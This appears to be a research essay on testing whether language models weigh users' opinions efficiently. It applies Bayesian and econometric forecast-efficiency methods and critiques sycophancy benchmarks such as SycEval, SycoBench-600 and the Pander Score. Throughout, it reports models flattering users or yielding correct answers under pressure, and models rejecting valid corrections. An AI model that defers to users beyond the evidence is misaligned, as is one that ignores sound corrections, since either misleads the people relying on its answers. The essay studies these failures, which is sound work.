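# Testing whether language models weigh their own evidence efficiently against users' opinions

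## When a user's disagreement is a reason to change an answer

Sycophancy in a language model is a tendency to agree with or please the user beyond what the evidence warrants. Researchers often look for it by asking a model a question, objecting to the answer, and measuring the flip rate, which is the share of cases in which the model then drops its first answer. A high flip rate is often a bad sign, but a user's disagreement can be a good reason to change an answer, because the user may know something the model doesn't. Whether a given change was sycophantic or sensible depends on how informative the user's opinion was. Economists have long faced the same question about professional forecasters, and they have regression tests for it.

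### A disagreement in numbers

Suppose a model answers yes to a yes/no question and the user says no. On such questions, the model is right 70% of the time and the user 80%. Their errors are independent, and yes and no are equally likely before either answers.

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence, compares how well each possible truth explains the disagreement. If the correct answer is yes, the model was right and the user wrong, which has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14. If the correct answer is no, the model was wrong and the user right, which has probability 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. The user's answer is therefore correct with probability 0.24 / (0.14 + 0.24), or about 63%, so the model should switch to it.

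If the user is right only 60% of the time, the two products become 0.28 and 0.18, and the user's answer is correct with probability 39%. The model should keep its answer but lower its confidence from 70% to 61%. The user may have typed the same words in both cases, but the cases differ in user reliability, which is how often the stated opinion is correct on the kind of question asked.

A user who is more accurate than the model will be right in more of their disagreements, whether or not their errors are independent. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, the model gets 70 right, the user gets 80 right, and both are right on *c*. The model alone is then right on 70 − *c* and the user alone on 80 − *c*, which is always 10 more. The overlap changes only the ratio. If their errors are independent, *c* is 56, and the user is right in 24 disagreements and the model in 14. If *c* is 65, because the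 two mostly know the same things, there are fewer disagreements, and the user is right in 15 and the model in 5.

The arithmetic is easier in log-odds, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), because independent pieces of evidence add up on that scale. A reliability of 70% corresponds to log-odds of 0.85, and 80% to 1.39. When model and user disagree, the difference of 0.54 favours the user and converts to a probability of 63%. Had they agreed, the sum of 2.23 would have made their shared answer 90% likely. Log-odds also stretch the ends of the probability scale, so a move from 0.95 to 0.99 is about eight times as large as a move from 0.50 to 0.55. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) uses log-odds for that reason to measure how far a model's expressed support follows the user's stance.

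So far the model's 70% has been an average over many questions, and a model can be surer of some answers than of others. If its confidence is to be of any use it needs calibration, meaning that of all the answers to which it gives 70%, about 70% turn out correct, and likewise at every other level. Where a calibrated model is 95% sure, the user with 80% reliability wins only 17% of disagreements. Where it is 55% sure, the same user wins 77%. (This supposes that the user stays at 80% on both kinds of question. In practice, questions that are hard for the model are often hard for people too.)

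### Switching and weighing

A test of whether a model treats opinions sensibly needs four quantities.

- The **own forecast** (*m*) is the answer or probability the model gives before it sees anyone else's opinion. Any method of getting such a probability, such as asking for one or sampling many answers, is confidence elicitation.
- The **stated opinion** (*u*) is the answer or probability that the prompt attributes to the user, a third party or a crowd. A summary of many people's views, such as a crowd median or a market price, is a consensus.
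- The **final forecast** (*f*) is the answer or probability the model gives after seeing the stated opinion.
- The **outcome** (*z*) is the correct answer, or what later happened.

One way to score a forecast is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not.

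Go back to the user who is right 80% of the time. The model's own forecast for yes is 0.70, and by Bayes' rule its final forecast should be 0.37. Here is what three possible final forecasts would cost on average:

| Final forecast for yes | Did the answer change? | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | no | 0.343 |
| 0.37 | yes | 0.233 |
| 0.00 | yes | 0.368 |

The flip rate counts the model that moves to 0.37 and the model that gives in completely the same way, because both have changed their answer. Yet giving in completely is worse than ignoring the user, even though the user was more likely to be right. The flip rate also misses errors with the user who is right 60% of the time, where the best final forecast is 0.61. A model that stays at 0.70 gives that user too little weight and one that drops to 0.52 gives too much, but both still answer yes, so neither counts as a flip.

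Whether the model changed its answer is therefore a different question from whether it gave the opinion the right weight. We can treat the final forecast as a weighted average of the model's own forecast and the stated opinion. The efficient weight (*h*) is the weight on the model's own forecast that minimizes the final forecast's expected error, and the actual weight (*k*) is the weight the model gives its own forecast. Over-deference means giving the stated opinion too much weight (*k* < *h*), and under-deference means giving it too little (*k* > *h*). Either one breaks forecast efficiency, the property that a forecast's errors cannot be predicted from information the forecaster had. If a model over-defers, anyone who knows the stated opinion can predict which way its final forecast will err.

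Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of the usual measures in *BASIL*. A model may change its answer as a rational response to what the user said. A drop in accuracy captures only switches from correct to incorrect answers, and only when the correct answer is known.

A model can also be too stubborn. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions paired with an assertion that contradicted the model's first answer. On half of the questions, the first answer was wrong and the assertion was correct. When the assertion came from the user, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it 78% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. Opus 5 is much better if flip rate is the only measure, but when the same assertion came from a source the researchers had described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook,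 Opus 5 still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet 5. If the sources were as trustworthy as described, 27% is too low. It is harder to say whether 21% is right for users, because the prompts did not state how reliable the user was.

Training a model to resist unsupported pushback can make it worse at responding to real evidence. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained small open models to keep correct answers when a user disagreed without giving evidence. On a set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B then gave up its correct answers 32.9 percentage points less often, but it also corrected its wrong answers about 50 points less often when shown real evidence. The same training improved both behaviours on questions about obscure people and things, but for Llama-3.1-8B it did harm on three of the four datasets.

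### What counts as sycophancy

Researchers agree that sycophancy is a problem but disagree about what counts as sycophancy. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 70 papers and surveyed 106 experts, 94.3% of whom called it a significant problem in current systems. The experts also rated 24 behaviours from −3 (highly non-sycophantic) to +3 (highly sycophantic). Their average ratings were stable, but the reliability of a single expert's rating was 0.184, where 1 is perfect agreement. They rated changing from a correct to an incorrect position after the user pushes back as the most sycophantic behaviour, at 2.13.

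The example above is a problem even for that item. A model that always switches to the answer of the user who is right 80% of the time is following the best policy available to it, yet in 37% of disagreements it will replace a correct answer with an incorrect one. It is unclear whether the model is sycophantic in those cases and sensible in the rest.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief, so whether a model is sycophantic depends on whether the user is right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as inappropriate agreement, where the context called for correction, qualification or resistance. This allows for warranted agreement, but someone still has to label each claim as valid or not. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad object to judging a revision by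 whether it turned out to be correct. The model does not have the answer key, and credible evidence sometimes supports the wrong answer, so they judge a revision by the support available when the model made it. This seems right, and it is how one would judge a human adviser. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) includes such an adviser in its definition, which asks whether someone knowledgeable, honest and objective would have said something materially different.

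Researchers disagree on the harder question of whether an opinion stated without an argument is evidence. Atwell and colleagues hold that a rational agent should treat it as evidence. To isolate the effect of the opinion being the user's, they compare a prompt in which "I" hold the opinion with one in which an unnamed third party holds it. Botas and colleagues count any movement towards the user's stance as pandering unless the user supplies new evidence. They accept that a patient who believes a doctor's diagnosis is not being sycophantic, so they choose propositions on which users are very unlikely to know anything the model does not, such as the claim that daily social media use makes teenagers more anxious. Ma and colleagues likewise treat "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer as pressure without information.

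Assuming that the user has nothing to add is fair for some questions, but it would be strange for a question about the user's own workplace. The efficient weight on the model's own evidence, *h*, covers both cases, so we don't have to decide in advance which applies. It is 1 when the user has nothing to add, so any movement toward the user's opinion is over-deference, and it is lower when the user is well informed. Calculating *h* requires knowing how reliable the user is.

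No such test can measure some of what people call sycophancy. Unwarranted praise, for example, can't be scored because there is no outcome to compare it with. A warm manner is also different from a changed judgement. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) reports that models that defer to users on substance to a similar degree differ a good deal in how receptive they sound.

### Three accounts of why models yield

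The oldest explanation for why models agree with users is that they are trained for human approval. After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually tunes it with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training pushes the first model towards answers that the second scores highly. If people like being agreed with, the model learns to agree. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) gave the classic account of this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, defining sycophancy as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. They tested five assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, and analysed 15,000 human comparisons. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although no single feature changed the probability that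 an answer was preferred by more than about six percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers. Sharma and colleagues conceded that whether a model should defer when challenged is "a nuanced question".

In the survey by Ye and colleagues, 88.7% of experts agreed that preference training is the primary cause. The newest data support this less strongly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded how validating the answers were in three sets of human comparisons. The preferred answer was more validating more often than it was less validating, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result in every set, and the preference for validation was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

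However, even a weak preference for agreement in the reward may change behaviour a lot if training optimises strongly for reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia proved that under light training, the rate of agreement with false beliefs changes by approximately β × Cov(*A*, *r*), where *A* records whether an answer agrees with the user, *r* is the answer's reward, and β is how strongly training optimises for reward. The covariance is taken over the answers the model would have given before this training.

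According to the updating account, the user is less special, because models learn to revise their answers based on anything in the prompt, including a user's claims. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, its main proponents, found that a false claim also moves models when it comes from someone other than the user. *Not One Belief* (2026) adds that for short factual questions, the answer the user states accounts for almost all of the effect, and the expression of disagreement for very little.

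The uncertainty account explains yielding by how unsure the model is of its answer. Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not Always Sycophancy*, found that most models yield more often on questions where their own repeated answers vary. They argue that if approval training were the sole cause, yielding would not depend on uncertainty. But approval training could produce the same pattern. In the analysis by Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, the effect of training scales with *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the model would have agreed with the user before the training. This product is close to zero when the model is sure and largest when it is most unsure.

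All three accounts can be partly true. Training for approval might work by strengthening a general habit of updating, with most of the effect on questions where the model is unsure. But none of the accounts establishes whether the model gives the user's opinion the right weight. An ideal Bayesian also yields more when unsure, as the figures for 95% and 55% confidence showed. Atwell and colleagues also point out that a pull towards the user can reduce error in a model that normally updates too little, which they call being right for the wrong reason. Such a model might seem to give the right weight to users who are right 80% of the time, but if the pull stays the same, it will defer too much to users who are right 60% of the time.

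## What existing sycophancy benchmarks measure

To show whether a model gives users' opinions the right weight, a benchmark needs a good answer to four questions:

- Are some of the users right? If all of them are wrong, a model gets a perfect score by never changing its mind.
- Could the model know how reliable the user is? If the prompt and the subject give no clue, it is hard to blame the model for yielding too much or too little.
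- Do the researchers measure the model's own confidence? The right amount of yielding depends on how sure the model is.
- Is there a standard for the correct amount of yielding? Without one, a flip rate of 40% may be too high or too low.

Published benchmarks tend to do well on one or two of these and badly on the rest.

### Counting changed answers

The simplest tests measure how often a model changes its answer when challenged. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) cites an experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models changed 46% of their classifications when asked only "are you sure?", averaged over ten models and seven tasks. The user gives no answer of their own in this test, so the model has almost nothing to weigh.

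In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) tested models with users who proposed answers, some of them correct. They put 500 algebra problems and 500 medical questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and used a later version of GPT-4o to compare each response with an answer key. They then sent rebuttals that contradicted the model's first answer, arguing for a wrong answer if the model had been right and for the correct one if it had been wrong. Each rebuttal came in four strengths. The first was a simple contradiction, and the next three successively added a claim to expertise, a justification, and a citation with an abstract. The researchers sent each series twice, once as a reply in the same conversation and once as a standalone objection that anticipated the answer.

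They counted every change between a correct and an incorrect answer as sycophancy. A change towards the truth was "progressive" and a change away from it "regressive". Adding up their counts by model and dataset gives 6,679 progressive and 2,250 regressive changes among 15,345 usable responses, so the overall rate is

(6,679 + 2,250) / 15,345 = 58.19%.

The progressive rate was 43.52% and the regressive rate 14.66%, so three quarters of the responses counted as sycophantic replaced a wrong answer with the right one. That share was 90% on the algebra problems and 52% on the medical questions. Gemini had the highest overall rate, at 62.47%, but the lowest regressive rate, at 9.25%. Claude Sonnet's overall rate was lower, at 57.44%, but its regressive rate was twice Gemini's, at 18.31%. Choosing the model with the lower overall rate may therefore mean choosing one that more often replaces a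 right answer with a wrong one.

These models moved towards the truth three times as often as away from it, but that doesn't show that they could tell correct rebuttals from incorrect ones. Both rates are shares of all responses, so they depend on how often the first answer was wrong. A model that couldn't tell good rebuttals from bad and gave in to 58% of them at random would produce almost exactly the split in SycEval if 75% of its first answers were wrong: 43.5% of its responses would be progressive changes and 14.5% regressive ones. If only 25% were wrong, the split would be reversed. To test whether a model can tell the difference, one needs the share of its wrong first answers that it corrected and the share of its right ones that it gave up.

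Another problem is that the team excluded more than a third of the 24,000 responses to rebuttals it collected, because the model had abstained or given an irrelevant reply. Only 816 of Gemini's 2,000 series of rebuttals remained. Some of the exclusions are surely harmless, but "I'm no longer sure" can be a sensible response to a disagreement, and a scheme with only correct and incorrect answers cannot record it.

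A real user's objection is informative if users object more often to wrong answers than to right ones. In SycEval, an objection follows every answer, so the objection alone is no evidence. But whenever the first answer is wrong, the rebuttal is supposed to propose the correct one, so the probability that the rebuttal is right equals the probability that the first answer was wrong. A calibrated model that knew this should switch when it is less than 50% sure of its first answer and otherwise stay, unless it can check the proposed answer, as it often can in algebra. The models had no way of knowing how the researchers had chosen the rebuttals. SycEval also did not record the models' confidence, so we cannot work out how close they came to yielding the right amount.

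Simple contradictions produced the most changes towards the truth. Rebuttals with a citation, which were meant to be more persuasive, produced the fewest, and also the most changes away from the truth. Fanous and colleagues conclude that models give too much weight to prompts that sound authoritative. That could explain the extra errors, but not why a citation would make models less likely to accept a correct answer. Perhaps the supporting text was poor, because a small model, Llama 3 8B, wrote it without seeing the question. *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, an audit of SycEval, describes two further confounds.

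*FIGS* (2026), which labels capitulation and warranted correction separately, gives some idea of how much the missing distinction matters. Of 40 responses that SycEval's method flagged as sycophantic, 9 were valid corrections. The method also did not flag 37 responses in which the model answered correctly but accommodated the user in a milder way, such as by flattery or hedging. *FIGS* does not dispute that SycEval measures reversals accurately.

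### Accepting corrections and resisting errors

An obvious improvement is to report separately how a model treats users who are right and users who are wrong, as *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) does. It tests seven proprietary and open-weight assistants on 600 multiple-choice questions across eight domains and three difficulty levels. The assistants face three kinds of pressure, each in three fixed wordings: an expression of doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. The benchmark also tests what Sinha calls correction selectivity, the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The assistants differed substantially on both measures, and those willing to change their answers were not necessarily selective.

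A*STAR's *AI's peer pressure problem in persuasion* describes DuET-PD, a similar two-sided test by researchers in Singapore. The researchers argued with nine models over several turns on questions of fact and safety, sometimes to correct the models and sometimes to mislead them.

Selectivity is a much better measure than a flip rate, because a model can't do well on it by always yielding or never yielding. But it doesn't settle how much a model should yield. Suppose model A accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 70% of wrong ones, while model B accepts 40% and 10%. If selectivity is the difference between the two acceptance rates, which may not be how Sinha calculates it, B scores 30 points and A scores 20.

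Now give both models the two users from the earlier example, who are right 80% and 60% of the time overall, and in 63% and 39% of their disagreements with the model. If *q* is the share of disagreements in which the user is right, *A*<sub>c</sub> the acceptance rate for correct suggestions and *A*<sub>w</sub> the rate for wrong ones, accuracy after a disagreement is

*q* × *A*<sub>c</sub> + (1 − *q*) × (1 − *A*<sub>w</sub>).

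| Policy | Accuracy after disagreeing with the 80% user | Accuracy after disagreeing with the 60% user |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 68% | 53% |
| Model B | 58% | 70% |
| Always keep the first answer | 37% | 61% |
| Always switch | 63% | 39% |

With the better-informed user, A, the less selective model, is 10 points more accurate than B, and B would do better if it always deferred to the user. With the other user, B is much more accurate than A. The acceptance rates are the same in both columns because the prompts don't indicate how reliable the user is. Judging deference therefore requires a benchmark with both correct and incorrect users, but someone still has to decide what mix of users the model should be prepared for.

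*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) suggests using the model's own judgement as the standard. Kim and Khashabi asked models to judge two conflicting responses side by side, and also presented one of them as a user's follow-up to the model's answer. Models endorsed that response more often when it came as a follow-up. They also accepted challenges more often when these included reasoning, even if the reasoning was wrong. The side-by-side verdict is a useful control because only the conversation around the responses differs between conditions. However, it can't be the whole standard, because the fact that a particular person holds a view may itself be evidence, and a side-by-side comparison removes that evidence along with the social pressure. Atwell and colleagues' *BASIL* instead compares the model's stated probabilities with a Bayesian update.

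### Measuring how far an answer moves

The Pander Score, by Botas and colleagues, measures sycophancy as a slope rather than a count of changed answers. Two language models wrote 11,172 prompts, about 32 for each of 349 propositions, with users who sound sceptical, neutral or convinced. The model under test receives only the prompt. Two judge models then estimate the probability that the user appears to assign to the proposition, *v*, and the probability that the response expresses, *c*. They infer *v* from the prompt. For *c*, they estimate what someone who would sincerely give that response would pay for a ticket worth $1 if the proposition is true.

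For each proposition *p*, the researchers then fit the line

logit(*c*) = *α*<sub>p</sub> + *β*<sub>p</sub> × logit(*v*) + error,

where logit stands for log-odds. The Pander Score is the average of the slopes *β*<sub>p</sub>, weighted by the number of usable prompts for each proposition and multiplied by 100. At a score of 20, the model's expressed belief moves on average a fifth as far as the user's.

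Each proposition has its own intercept *α*<sub>p</sub>, so that the slope reflects only how the model's answers differ between users who ask about the same claim. With a single shared intercept, a model that ignored its users entirely would still seem to agree with them if users who sound convinced tended to ask about well-supported claims. The intercept is the log-odds that the model expresses to a user who seems to put the claim at exactly 50%, so it is a rough stand-in for the model's own forecast.

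Here are the scores of some flagship models as of August 2026. In conversational prompts, the user mostly wants an answer, and in instructional prompts, the user gives the model a task that takes the claim for granted.

| Model | Conversational score | Instructional score |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | 28 | 70 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google DeepMind) | 16 | 65 |
| Grok 4.6 (xAI) | 14 | 34 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7 | 18 |
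| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 5 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 1 | 19 |

Sceptics in the dataset have an average apparent belief of 0.19, and believers 0.78. A model that expresses 30% belief in a claim to a typical sceptic will express about 48% to a typical believer if its slope is 0.28, about 74% if its slope is 0.70, and still about 30% if its slope is 0.01.

All 18 models scored higher on instructions than in conversation. Botas and colleagues kept only instructions where an accurate view seemed to matter to the user or to others, because going along with a premise is often fine, as when someone asks for debate talking points. In one example, the user asks for a sign with an exaggerated health claim. Grok 4.6 repeated the exaggerated number, while Claude Fable 5 wrote the sign with one in the range that meta-analyses support.

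A score of zero means only that the model's expressed belief does not depend on the user's. A model that answered "fifty-fifty" to everything would score zero, and so would one that was confidently wrong about every proposition, whatever the user believed. The equation doesn't include whether the propositions are true, so it can't distinguish these models from one with excellent judgement.

Like the efficient weight, the efficient slope depends on what the user knows. It is zero for a user with nothing to add. At the other extreme, it is 1 if the user is calibrated and has evidence independent of the model's, and both started from even odds, because their log-odds then add. If the model's forecast is 30% and such a user says 80%, the model should move to 63%. If it stays at 30%, it gets a perfect Pander Score but makes a worse forecast. Most real users are between these extremes, and their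 position varies from question to question.

A slope of zero is still a fair target for the propositions that Botas and colleagues chose, on which users should have nothing to add. They also screened out prompts containing new evidence. The design of their dataset supports the same target, though they don't make this argument themselves. Each proposition, true or false, gets a balanced set of sceptics, neutral users and believers, so the user's stance is no guide to the truth within the dataset and the efficient slope is zero. The weakness of this argument is that the model isn't told about this balance. The instructions for writing the prompts suggest user roles such as academic researcher, financial advisor and insurance underwriter, and outside the benchmark an underwriter's opinion about insurance is some evidence even when it comes without reasons.

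A clearly positive score on these propositions is good evidence of over-deference, but it can't reveal under-deference, because the benchmark includes no users the model should defer to. The researchers acknowledge that a model with unreasonably rigid beliefs could score well.

Another difficulty is that the size of the slope depends on which model judges the responses and which model writes the prompts. Swapping one judge for another barely changes the rankings, but it does change the scores. GPT-5.4-mini, judging alone, gives every model a higher instructional score than Gemini 3 Flash does, by 6 to 34 points. Every model's conversational score is also 8 to 22 points higher on prompts that GPT-5.4-mini wrote. These differences would be a serious problem for an efficiency test, though not for a leaderboard, because an efficiency test has to compare the actual amount of movement with the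 correct amount. An error of 20 points could change the verdict.

### When less sycophancy means too little deference

Beigi, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories*, tested whether methods of reducing sycophancy also make models ignore users who are right. They took 1,000 cases in which a model had answered incorrectly and added a user who gave the correct answer but said they were not sure of it. Then they measured how often the model accepted the correction. They did this with three small open models and four ways of reducing sycophancy:

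| Method | LLaMA2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model to think step by step | 75.2% | 60.9% | 73.3% |
| Fine-tuning on examples of disagreement with wrong users | 35.2% | 27.4% | 46.7% |
| Reinforcement learning on final answers (GRPO) | 47.8% | 35.9% | 50.2% |
| SMART, the researchers' own method | 72.1% | 64.8% | 79.6% |

The fine-tuned models accepted fewer than half of the valid corrections. There are no results for the unmodified models, so we can't say exactly how much of this the fine-tuning caused. The closest baseline is the step-by-step prompt, which doesn't change the model's weights. Fine-tuned models had acceptance rates 27 to 40 percentage points lower than models given that prompt.

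The fine-tuning raised the models' accuracy from 7–12% to 20–24% on questions where the user made a false claim. Without the false claim, the original models scored 48–57% on the same kind of question. The fine-tuned models therefore still usually followed users who were wrong, and they rejected most corrections from users who were right.

Step-by-step prompting had the opposite pattern, with high acceptance of corrections but only 4–9% accuracy against false claims. SMART did well on both measures, with 43–50% accuracy against false claims. It searches for chains of reasoning in which each step reduces uncertainty about the correct answer, then trains the model to reason that way. The result suggests that a model can learn to resist users who are wrong while still accepting valid corrections, at least when it is trained on questions with known answers.

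An acceptance rate of 27.4% does not by itself prove under-deference. All 1,000 users were right, so a model that accepted every suggestion would get the best score. If people who say "I am not sure" are usually wrong, rejecting most of their suggestions could be sensible. Stronger evidence of under-deference is that the same base models, with different training, accepted more good corrections and fewer false claims.

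Ma and colleagues put both sides into one test. It divides questions by whether the model's first answer was right. Where it was right, the user names a wrong answer and asks "Are you sure?" Where it was wrong, the model receives a note with evidence for the correct answer. The two rates are

- unsupported yielding = right answers that the model gives up under pressure / all right first answers, and
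- rational updating = wrong answers that the model corrects after seeing evidence / all wrong first answers.

This fixes the problem with SycEval's denominators. Before any extra training, average unsupported yielding was 70.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, 73.6% for Llama-3.2-3B, 49.9% for Gemma-3-4B and 17.1% for Qwen3-8B. Rational updating varied much less, from 53.7% to 64.1%.

The researchers also presented the same evidence as the user's own claim, replacing "Here is a reference note" with "I think". Rational updating fell for all four models, by between 7 and 15 points on average, whereas a simple tendency to agree with users should have made them more likely to update. The largest drop was for Qwen3-8B on fact-checking questions, from 81.2% to 45.6%. It may be reasonable to trust a reference note more than a user, but the evidence was the same, and the models could have judged it on its merits.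 They seem to discount good evidence because a user provides it, even though they also drop correct answers when a user pushes back without evidence.

Resistance training harmed Llama-3.1's use of evidence. Training the same model to follow evidence on mathematical word problems raised its rational updating by 15.0 points, but also raised its unsupported yielding by 11.7. Training on both goals together helped, but every model still failed to improve on both in at least one of the four datasets. Qwen3-8B failed to do so in three, perhaps because it was already good at resisting pressure. Some of the harm from resistance training may have been more general. On the fact-checking questions where it hurt Llama-3.1 most, the model's accuracy without any user feedback fell too, by 7.1 points.

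Ma and colleagues suggest that this is because both behaviours use many of the same internal mechanisms. On one dataset, they ranked the models' neurons by how much each contributed to yielding and to updating. Depending on the model, 32 to 45 of the top 50 neurons were the same for both behaviours. Pressure and evidence also produced average changes in internal activity that pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities from 0.40 to 0.84 (1 would mean the same direction). When the researchers removed the shared part of these directions before using them to steer the models, steering improved updating without increasing yielding in 10 of 36 settings, up from 5.

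These results fit the updating account of sycophancy fairly well. They are less informative about efficiency, because the test has no difficult cases. Every bare claim is false and every note supports the truth, so a model could get a perfect score by ignoring claims and following notes. That rule would do badly with a well-informed user who gives no explanation, and worse with a misleading document. The researchers acknowledge that their setup excludes unreliable sources and false evidence.

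### Which data could support an efficiency test

SycoBench-600 is the best place to start, because Sinha has released the raw logs and the questions have answer keys. An analyst could take each assistant's acceptance rates for correct and wrong suggestions and calculate for which users its behaviour makes sense. The assistant does better than both always keeping its answer and always switching when the share of disagreements in which the user is right, *q*, satisfies

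*A*<sub>w</sub> / (*A*<sub>w</sub> + *A*<sub>c</sub>) < *q* < (1 − *A*<sub>w</sub>) / (2 − *A*<sub>w</sub> − *A*<sub>c</sub>).

For the imaginary Model A this range is 44% to 75%, and for Model B it is 20% to 60%. The formula assumes that either the user or the model is right, so cases in which both are wrong need separate treatment. The 600 items come from only 272 distinct question stems, so the standard errors should allow for that. Estimating how much weight an assistant gives its own view would require running the questions again and recording the assistant's confidence.

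The data from Ma and colleagues is promising for a different reason. To study the models' internals, they calculated the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the correct answer and a particular wrong answer, without and with the user's message. These two values are log-odds versions of the own forecast and the final forecast, and anyone can calculate them because the models have open weights. The dataset lacks informative users, but one could add them by giving correct bare claims to models that were wrong and misleading notes to models that were right.

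The Pander data is public under a permissive licence and much larger, with about 201,000 responses. According to its documentation, it is not a truth benchmark, and many of its propositions are moral or politically contested claims with no agreed answer. Even with an answer key for the others, the data could only be used to test for over-deference, because the stances are balanced. An analyst would also have to handle 978 empty responses from Claude Fable 5, while no other model has more than 26 empty or failed responses.

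| Benchmark | Are some users right? | Could the model know how reliable the user is? | Is its own confidence measured? | Is there a standard for yielding? | Use in an efficiency test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | Yes, when the first answer is wrong | No | No | No, every change counts as sycophancy | Limited: the published counts lack confidence |
| SycoBench-600 | Yes | At most from an appeal to authority | Not in its two main measures | For the direction, not the amount | Good: raw logs and answer keys, but confidence needs new runs |
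| Pander Score, Botas and colleagues | Stances are balanced, with no answer key | Partly, from the subject and the user's role | Roughly, through the intercept | Yes, no movement at all | One-sided: can show over-deference only |
| Over-correction test, Beigi and colleagues | All of them | Only from "I am not sure" | No | Yes, accept every correction | Little without matching wrong users |
| Two-turn test, Ma and colleagues | Bare claims never, evidence always | Only from whether there is evidence | Yes, in the study of internals | Yes, ignore bare claims and follow evidence | Good after adding informative users and misleading notes |

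## How economists test whether forecasters overweight their own information

Economists test for forecast efficiency by checking whether anything a forecaster knew at the time predicts their errors. If something does, the forecaster weighed it incorrectly and could have used it to improve the forecast. Suppose an analyst's earnings forecasts tend to be too high when they are above the average of other analysts' forecasts, and too low when they are below it. The analyst would have done better by staying closer to the average, so they gave it too little weight. Economists can tell this without knowing how skilled the analyst is or what private information they had.

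### Regressing errors on deviations

Chen and Jiang (2005), in *Analysts' Weighting of Private and Public Information*, turned this principle into a test of how stock analysts weigh their own information against the consensus. In their model, the analyst has an own forecast, *m*, and knows the consensus, *u*. Each equals the outcome, *z*, plus an error. The errors are normally distributed, average zero and are independent of each other. The precision of each forecast, *p*<sub>m</sub> or *p*<sub>u</sub>, is 1 divided by the variance of its error. If the analyst knows nothing else about *z*, the best estimate weights the two forecasts by their precision:

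E[*z* | *m*, *u*] = *hm* + (1 − *h*)*u*, where *h* = *p*<sub>m</sub> / (*p*<sub>m</sub> + *p*<sub>u</sub>).

The analyst may use a different weight, *k*, so the final forecast is

*f* = *km* + (1 − *k*)*u*.

Subtracting the first equation from the second gives the error we should expect:

E[*f* − *z* | *m*, *u*] = (*k* − *h*)(*m* − *u*).

Researchers can't use this equation directly, because analysts publish *f* and keep *m* to themselves. But the definition of *f* implies that *f* − *u* = *k*(*m* − *u*). Replacing *m* − *u* with (*f* − *u*)/*k* gives

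E[*f* − *z* | *m*, *u*] = (1 − *h*/*k*)(*f* − *u*).

Everything in this equation except the weights is public. Regressing the error, *f* − *z*, on the deviation from the consensus, *f* − *u*, gives a slope of 1 − *h*/*k*. The slope is zero if the analyst weights efficiently, positive if they give their own information too much weight (under-deference) and negative if they give it too little (over-deference). An analyst with poor information has a low *h*, but can still get a slope of zero by staying close to the consensus. The regression is therefore a better test than the distance from the consensus, which depends on skill as well as weighting.

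For example, suppose the consensus for a company's earnings is $1.00 a share and an analyst's own forecast is $1.10. Measured in cents, the consensus has an error variance of 40 and the analyst's own forecast 60, so *h* is 0.4 and the efficient final forecast is $1.04. Here is what different weights would lead to:

| Weight on own forecast (*k*) | Final forecast | Expected error | Slope | Share of forecasts that overshoot | Average squared error |
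|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | $1.03 | −1 cent | −0.33 | 44% | 25 |
| 0.4 | $1.04 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 24 |
| 0.5 | $1.05 | +1 cent | 0.20 | 56% | 25 |
| 1.0 | $1.10 | +6 cents | 0.60 | 78% | 60 |

(The last three columns are averages over many forecasts with the same variances.) Weights of 0.3 and 0.5 are equally far from efficient and reduce accuracy by the same amount, but their slopes are −0.33 and 0.20. The slope is often easier to interpret when converted into *k*/*h* = 1/(1 − slope), which is 0.75 in the first case and 1.25 in the second. Either mistake reduces accuracy only slightly, so with enough data the regression can detect misweighting that hardly matters.

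The overshooting column reports Chen and Jiang's second test, which uses only signs. A forecast overshoots if its error has the same sign as its deviation from the consensus, as when it is above both the consensus and the outcome. If analysts weight information efficiently, the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side of the forecast, so 50% of forecasts should overshoot. A higher percentage means that analysts put too much weight on their own information. Every forecast counts equally in this test, so a few very large errors can't drive the result, as they can in a regression.

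Neither test can assess a forecaster who always repeats the consensus, because there are no deviations to measure, even though repeating it may be the most extreme over-deference possible. Random variation in the final forecast also looks like overweighting, because it enters both *f* − *z* and *f* − *u* and pushes the slope up. An analyst who uses the right weight on average but is inconsistent from one forecast to the next will therefore have a positive slope.

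### What the earnings forecasts showed

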